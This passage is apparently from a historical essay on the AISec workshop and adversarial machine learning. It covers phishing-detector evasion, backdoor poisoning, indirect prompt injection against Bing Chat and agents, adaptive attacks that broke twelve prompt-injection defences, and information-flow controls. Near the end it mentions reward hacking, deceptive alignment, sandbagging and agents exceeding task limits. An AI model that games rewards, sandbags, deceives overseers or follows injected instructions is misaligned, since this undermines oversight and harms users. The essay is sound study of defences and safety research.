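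This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, because the sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. A well-optimised attack would aim to make the detector confident that the page was harmless, and such a page would never have reached the reviewers. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged a different problem, that nobody can tell from a finished page whether its maker used a gradient. In their conference slides (2023), they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

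The third case study concerns a 2021 competition to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed 320 queries and finished on the last of the 42 days. A contestant working alone needed 608 queries but finished on day 12. Another team made 9,982 queries, probably with an automated method that took little human work. Papers often measure the effort of an attack in queries, and by that measure the Kaspersky team's attack took the least. Apruzzese and colleagues argued that it had probably taken far more skilled labour. The finishing dates overstate the difference in labour, however, because the winners had waited to see how their rivals did.

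The group also reviewed all 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning, 63% used images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five experimented on a real system. Only three gave the cost of an attack or defence in money, and none of those counted people's time.

Apruzzese and colleagues recommended that researchers:

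- describe threats to the whole system, not just to the model;
- estimate what attacks and defences cost, including human effort;
- work more closely with companies, which could help by offering rewards for reported flaws and publishing outlines of their systems;
- release their code, and treat mistakes found in it as something to learn from.

They also saw value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. This departs from the advice to test every defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

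### Worst-case tests and future attackers

Carlini and colleagues had partly answered this criticism in their 2019 guide by distinguishing three reasons for measuring robustness: to stop real attackers, to learn how badly a system could behave in the worst case, and to measure progress in machine learning that ordinary accuracy does not capture. A spam filter whose attackers cannot see the model needs a different test from a self-driving car's vision system. Carlini and colleagues conceded that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm such cars.

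This is a good defence of the tests. If a designer claims that a detector withstands informed attackers, it is useful to show that it does not, whether or not criminals have tried. But many designers justified their work by the danger to deployed systems, and a worst-case test on small photographs is weak evidence of that danger. Carlini came close to accepting this point. In a talk called *Adversarial attacks that matter*, he asked "Do we have real attacks yet?" and urged researchers to attack real systems, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, under realistic threat models.

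The fact that criminals do not use gradients may also matter less than the title of the Apruzzese paper suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best, instead of using the gradient to choose the changes. Both methods exploit the same weakness, though the random one is less efficient. The attacker still needs to see which changes help, and operators of network intrusion detectors do not let outsiders query them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats Apruzzese's observation that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade such a detector.

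Another reply is that attacks may become more common. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that worst-case behaviour will matter more as people use machine learning where mistakes have serious consequences, and treats adversarial tests as a simpler problem to practise on. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that nobody can rule out stronger attackers in future. Phishers blur logos because it works, and they would have reason to try something harder if it stopped working. This is a reason to deal with blurred logos first, but it does not show that a defence against tiny pixel changes would stop whatever phishers tried next.

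### How much access outsiders have

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many systems are open to attack, which case studies cannot show. They considered the six most studied attacks: poisoning, evasion, backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training), model stealing (copying a model by querying it), membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) and attribute inference (learning sensitive properties of that data). They listed the access each attack requires, such as a way to alter training data, and asked practitioners whether outsiders had it.

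The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions. Of the 271 people who took part, 201 answered all of them. Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so the sample was not random. They did not require participants to know about security, but they included only people who worked directly with AI, not those who only used products such as ChatGPT.

All six attacks were possible in some of the systems. Outsiders could usually either query a model and see its outputs or not reach it at all. Researchers often overestimated attackers, for example by assuming they could alter an unrealistic share of the training data or send an unrealistic number of queries. Model stealing was sometimes unnecessary, because anyone with direct access to a model doesn't need to reconstruct it from its outputs. The survey supports the 2011 AISec paper's warning against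 assuming an all-knowing attacker, but not the stronger claim that the attacks are imaginary. Some attacks need few queries or little data, and the survey mainly measured public access, so it missed much of what an insider could do.

The survey shows where attacks could happen but doesn't measure how often they do. In the group's earlier study of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), which Biggio co-authored, some participants reported real-world cases of poisoning and evasion.

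### When robustness is worth its price

Even where an attack is possible, a more robust model may be the wrong remedy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argued in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, presented at the AIES conference on AI and ethics, that most applications have no immediate need for robust models. Robust training lowers accuracy and can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Changes elsewhere in the system may require fewer resources. For example, a company can cryptographically sign its training data to guard against poisoning, or use differential privacy to limit leaks.

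They compared the two kinds of model with a simple calculation. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy *A*, that a fraction *p* of its inputs are attacks, and that every attack succeeds. A robust model treats attacks like any other input, but its accuracy is lower by *z*. If all errors cost the same, and training costs are ignored, the two models do equally well when

*z* = *A* · *p*.

If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, and current methods often lose more.

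The answer depends heavily on assuming equal costs. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the same calculation allows the robust model to lose almost 48 percentage points. Raff and colleagues recognised that costs can differ this much, for example when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, but a fraudster who finds an input that works can reuse it. Goodfellow had made much the same point in 2018, arguing that for security, the number of errors a model makes matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Raff and colleagues' argument is therefore convincing for a model that few people would want to attack, but much less so for fraud detection.

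### AISec's applied work

The critics largely exempted the research tradition that AISec came from. Gilmer and colleagues said their criticism did not apply to some older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, and they built their classification of attackers on the Berkeley taxonomy. Apruzzese and colleagues called the 2011 AISec paper "seminal", although their review of published papers covered CCS but not AISec.

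The workshop's programmes contain more of the work the critics wanted. Of the 21 papers in the ACM's 2023 proceedings, four dealt with malware and one with phishing pages. The phishing paper, *Raze to the Ground* (2023), by Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, including Biggio, respects the constraints a real phisher faces. Its attack changes a page's HTML without altering the page's appearance or function, and uses the detector's outputs to choose among those changes. The attack needed only 30 queries to defeat state-of-the-art detectors.

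One of the malware papers, *Lookin' Out My Backdoor!* by D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues, shows that the success of a backdoor attack depends heavily on the attacker's access. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector could plant a reliable backdoor by poisoning 32 of 32,000 training files, while one who used a simple trigger and could not change labels had little success even after poisoning 30% of the files.

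However, these realistic problems did not usually involve deployed systems. None of the five abstracts mentions an attack on a detector in commercial use. The malware researchers worked with public datasets, research models or, in one case, scan reports from real antivirus products. At the main CCS conference that year, by contrast, Miao et al. (2023) tested whether phishing pages could evade Google's detector, which was producing more than 3.5 million warnings a week. AISec did publish an attack on a live product in 2023, but it was an indirect prompt injection attack on a chatbot, Microsoft's Bing Chat. Another paper that year, *Broken Promises* by Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, warned about laboratory tests in general. It found that models that search software for security flaws had partly learned misleading patterns in their datasets, which accounted for performance losses of up to 30%.

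By 2025, traditional security applications had become a smaller part of the workshop. The ACM's 2025 programme lists 24 papers, most about language models or privacy. One covers fraud in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, another suspicious logins, and a third, *E-PhishGEN*, phishing emails. *E-PhishGEN*, which Apruzzese co-wrote, aims to provide better data for research on phishing detection. It won the best-paper award.

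He, Grosse and Raff all reviewed papers for AISec that year. The Apruzzese paper grew out of discussions at a 2022 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre. Biggio, Carlini, Laskov and Konrad Rieck, all AISec authors, organised the seminar. Much of the criticism thus came from people close to the workshop, though they published their main critiques elsewhere.

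## Robustness in AI safety and language-model security, 2016–2026

Both sides of the dispute over realistic attackers assumed that someone outside a system was trying to make it fail. AI safety researchers started from the worry that a system could do serious harm without an attacker. They added adversarial robustness to their agendas because the two problems have a similar structure.

### Two safety agendas

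In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harm from poor design. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to clean faster, or put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting with ways to mop. By "robustness" they meant coping with unfamiliar conditions, as when a robot trained in an office is used on a factory floor. They treated deliberate attacks as part of a separate subject, security, which they covered in one line with six references in a list of related problems.

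The paper discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking. Designers often train a system by giving it a numerical reward for good results, and reward hacking means earning that reward in a way the designer did not intend. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes. If the reward comes from a neural network trained to score the robot's work, the robot may also find situations that the network wrongly scores highly. Amodei and colleagues compared such errors to adversarial examples and suggested adversarial training as a partial remedy.

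Suppose that *r*(*x*) is the true value of an outcome *x* and *r̂*(*x*) is the learned estimate. A system trained to maximise *r̂* will tend to find outcomes where *r̂*(*x*) − *r*(*x*) is large, just as a spammer looks for messages that a filter badly misjudges. Unlike the spammer's search, this happens without anyone intending harm.

Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) devoted a section of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* to attackers. They agreed with much of the 2018 criticism by Gilmer's group and urged researchers to study visible changes, unforeseen attacks, and attackers who can send few or no queries. They also linked adversarial robustness to reward hacking more explicitly, arguing that learned reward functions have to be adversarially robust and that researchers should "regularly test them for exploitable loopholes".

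They considered some problems more urgent than robustness. On a three-point scale, they gave it the middle score for importance and expected progress. They gave it the lowest score for neglect because it was already among the ten most studied topics at leading conferences, though they considered unforeseen attacks a fairly neglected topic.

Two agendas for AI safety research drew on the same people and ideas as AISec, but neither cites a paper from the workshop. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) has 170 references, including the Berkeley group's 2010 journal article. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) has 210, including Biggio's 2013 paper, the 2018 and 2020 studies that broke published defences, and a paper from a different ACM workshop on AI security. Carlini helped write the 2021 agenda in the same year that he co-edited AISec's proceedings for the second time, and Tramèr gave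 feedback on the agenda.

### Where red teaming came from

Red teaming means attacking one's own system, or having others do so, to find its failures. Hendrycks and colleagues mention it only in an appendix, as one of several practices the field should make standard. Red teaming is much older than machine learning. Armed forces appointed "red teams" to play the enemy in exercises, and companies hire security specialists to break into their networks.

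In 2022 two groups applied red teaming to language models. Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one model to write questions that would draw offensive replies from another. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic recruited people to try to get harmful replies from the company's models.

Security specialists also brought red teaming into AI companies. Mikel Rodriguez, who led red teaming at Google DeepMind, gave a keynote at the 16th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec) in 2023. He had earlier built an AI red team at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, where his group worked with companies to publish ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems. AISec gave this work an audience, but there is little evidence that red teaming began there.

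### Instructions hidden in data

AISec has a stronger claim to have influenced research on indirect prompt injection. Its reviewers gave the 2023 best-paper award to *Not what you've signed up for*, by Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, which showed how a third party could take control of an application built on a language model.

The flaw arises because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents it has to read as one stream of text. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a well-built database treats whatever a customer types into a form as data, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no equally reliable boundary because it has learned to follow instructions written in ordinary language, which documents can also contain. Anyone who can put text where the application will read it, such as on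 a web page or in an email, can therefore try to direct the model.

The name "prompt injection" was already in use. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, credit the idea to Riley Goodside and Simon Willison, who described it in 2022. In the early demonstrations, the attacker typed the text. Greshake and colleagues considered an attacker who never uses the application and whose victim is the user. Indirect prompt injection therefore also differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to make the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

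"Not What You've Signed Up For: Compromising Real-World LLM-Integrated Applications with Indirect ..." (AISec 2023) tested Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications built for the study on OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper groups the possible harms into six classes: gathering private information, committing fraud, breaking into other systems, spreading malware, manipulating what the user reads, and making the service unavailable. The possible harm depends largely on what the application can do. One that only summarises web pages can mislead its user, while one that also reads private files and sends messages can leak those files.

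These were demonstrations and did not measure how often an attack would succeed, but the attacker needed neither gradients nor access to the model.

The paper's influence cannot all be credited to AISec, because its authors had posted it online in February 2023, nine months before the workshop met. Later researchers cite both versions. NIST included the attack in its taxonomy, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language-model applications. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported tests for it in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models.

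In 2023, only one AISec paper had a title that mentioned language models. In 2025, five of the 24 papers in the ACM's programme for AISec were about prompt injection or jailbreaks.

### A forgotten testing norm

By then, many researchers had proposed defences against both attacks, but most had tested them poorly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways of testing them. Some designers reused a fixed list of attacks from earlier papers. Others ran a general-purpose automated attack with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. Some designers of image-classifier defences had made the same mistake earlier by relying on the fast gradient sign method.

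Nasr and colleagues took twelve defences and adapted their attacks to each. They defeated all twelve, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had reported success rates near zero. The defences were of four kinds:

- **Extra wording in the prompt**, meant to keep the model on the user's task. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of these defences, and adapted attacks more than 95% of the time.
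- **Training on known attacks.** For one such defence, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.
- **Separate models that filter text.** Three of the four failed more than 90% of the time. The fourth did a little better, at 71%.
- **Hidden checks that the attacker is assumed not to know about.** One failed 76% of the time against an attacker who did not know how it worked, and 95% against one who did.

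The last result illustrates Kerckhoffs' principle: secrecy helped a little, but the defence was weak without it.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the tests, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The participants were credited with a success if any one of them succeeded, so the result does not show that an individual would have done better than the program.

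The study is a limited guide to everyday risk. Nasr and colleagues allowed the attacker a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. They accepted that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. Critics who wanted researchers to report the resources an attack requires would learn little from these percentages. But the study is strong evidence against the designers' reports that their defences stopped nearly all attacks.

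Nasr and colleagues judge the testing of language-model defences "strictly worse" than that of image defences a decade earlier. They cite Carlini and Wagner's 2017 AISec study twice, once for the point that defending against one fixed attack proves little and once for showing that an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector together. Most designers had not followed the workshop's best-known advice on testing, even though it was available.

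Wagner had helped design two of the twelve defences, both of which relied on training against known attacks. Chawin Sitawarin, one of the main contributors to the new study, had worked with him on one of the two. In the same month, October 2025, Carlini, Sitawarin and Wagner had another prompt-injection defence on the AISec programme. The same researchers often both build and break defences, and knowing the norm evidently does not guarantee that a defence will withstand attacks.

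Researchers disagree about how much earlier work on adversarial robustness applies to language models. Nasr and colleagues regard jailbreaks and prompt injections as "the exact same" problems that the field has studied for a decade. Lea Schönherr, a security researcher at the CISPA research centre in Germany, told the 17th AISec workshop in 2024 that established methods do not transfer easily to generative models. The two views are compatible if the principle of adaptive testing still applies but the older tools do not. Nasr and colleagues themselves found gradient-based attacks unreliable on language models.

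### Harder problems

Rando and colleagues took a bleaker view in a 2026 paper at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Carlini and Tramèr also co-authored this paper. Its full title asserts that the study of attacks on language models "is not making any progress", which they attribute to the problems becoming harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An attack on a language model succeeds if the reply is harmful, but harm is much harder to define than a wrong label. A model that repeats harmful text the user supplied has revealed nothing new, but a loose definition would count it as a failure. What the attacker may do is also hard to define. With images, researchers limited the size of the change because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog proves nothing. A language model is supposed to refuse certain requests however the user words them, so there is no natural limit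 on the input. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model.

Attacks on language models are hard to find automatically because text consists of separate words and symbols, which cannot vary smoothly as pixel values do. People still find better attacks than programs do. This makes defences harder to build, since the adversarial training that Mądry's group developed depends on a good automatic search. Without one, designers can train a model on attacks they know about, but not on the worst ones.

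Evaluation often depends on a second language model that judges whether replies are harmful. The judge makes mistakes, and attackers may be able to fool it. If a defence uses a similar model as a filter, the two will tend to miss the same harmful replies, so the defence may get a nearly perfect score. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so researchers must also measure how helpful it remains across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

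The same difficulties affect older topics. Researchers could find out whether a record was in a small model's training data by retraining the model without it and comparing the two versions. Doing this for a large language model takes too much computation, and the question also becomes unclear, because a model may reproduce the plot of a Harry Potter novel after training on reviews and encyclopedia articles but not the book. Prompt injection is a partial exception, because the attacker often has a definite aim, such as getting an agent to send an email, and a test can check whether the agent did it.

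Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views:

- Researchers are finally studying real security problems instead of toy ones, so the difficulty is a sign of maturity. This is close to what Gilmer's group had asked for.
- Jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because some replies are wrong in any context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.
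- Several layers of imperfect protection may be enough in practice. They agree that layers protect users, but warn that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.
- Newer models are already harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but most models still fail against a determined attacker, and rare failures matter more as models become more capable.

The last concession makes the title an exaggeration, since making ordinary attacks fail more often is some progress. The argument is much stronger for worst-case security. They propose that researchers state whether a paper is about real-world security or scientific understanding and, if it is about understanding, study narrow, formally defined problems. This would make results comparable, but research on small image changes already had a formal definition, and Gilmer's group had found that success on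 those changes did not carry over to others.

The paper cites three AISec papers: the Berkeley group's from 2011, the 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection, and a 2024 paper on prompt injection. Where it mentions detectors of adversarial images that later failed, it cites Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper from the IEEE symposium instead of their AISec study of ten detectors from the same year. Counting citations can therefore understate the workshop's influence.

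### Limiting what an agent can do

Another response is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and to limit the damage. This matters most for agents, which use tools to act on a user's behalf. Boris Köpf of Microsoft described one such method, information-flow control, in a 2026 AISec keynote. Software outside the model labels each piece of data by how confidential and trustworthy it is. It tracks those labels as the agent works and applies fixed rules about where the data may go and what it may influence.

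For example, an assistant might read a stranger's email while it has access to the user's contracts. The software labels the email as untrusted and the contracts as confidential. A rule could forbid the assistant to send a contract to an outside address once the email has influenced its actions. The rule would still apply even if hidden instructions in the email had fooled the model completely.

Köpf contrasted this with defences that work only with some probability and with systems that make the agent less autonomous by asking a person to approve every important action. None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated enforced rules of this kind, so their results do not count against this approach. Carlini and Tramèr had also helped write *Defeating prompt injections by design* (2025), which takes a similar approach. Enforcing such rules also fits the industry critics' advice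 to look first at the system around the model.

A fixed rule that blocks all untrusted influence would make some agents useless, because they have to act on what strangers write, such as a customer's request to change a delivery address. Eugene Bagdasarian of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who proposed a related system in a keynote at the ACM workshop in 2025, left open how to decide which context to trust and how to write good policies for ambiguous cases. Fixed rules also do not solve jailbreaks, where the text of the reply may be harmful.

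They could, however, restrain an agent that misbehaves without being attacked. Amodei and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that techniques from computer security might isolate an agent's reward signal so that the agent could not tamper with it.

### Safety reaches AISec

AI safety has also influenced AISec. The workshop's 2024 and 2025 calls for papers each had a single line on the "safety and ethical issues" of generative AI. The 2026 call has a section called "AI Safety and Trustworthiness" with ten topics. Two of them, scalable oversight (supervising a system when checking everything it does is impractical) and specification gaming (another name for reward hacking), resemble problems in the 2016 agenda.

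Other topics concern models that may be deceptive. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different aim. In sandbagging, it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Unlike a spam filter or a hijacked assistant, such a model is not under attack, so the Berkeley taxonomy has no obvious place for it.

The 2026 programme was more traditional than the call for papers. It had 15 papers on using AI for security and privacy and 24 on the security and privacy of AI, with no separate session on safety. One of the two winning papers proposed using prompt injection against AI systems that carry out cyberattacks. The other examined how filters and automated jailbreak tools leak data. A runner-up, which Tramèr and Wagner co-wrote, provided a benchmark for attacks that persist in an agent's memory.

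None of the four honoured papers has deceptive alignment or scalable oversight as its stated subject. In one keynote, Alexandra Dmitrienko of the University of Duisburg-Essen discussed how an attacker could undo safety training by manipulating parts of the model. The other runner-up, *ScopeBench*, by researchers at the security company Dreadnode, came closest to the concerns of the 2016 agenda. It tests whether agents stay within the agreed limits of a task when under pressure to reach a goal.
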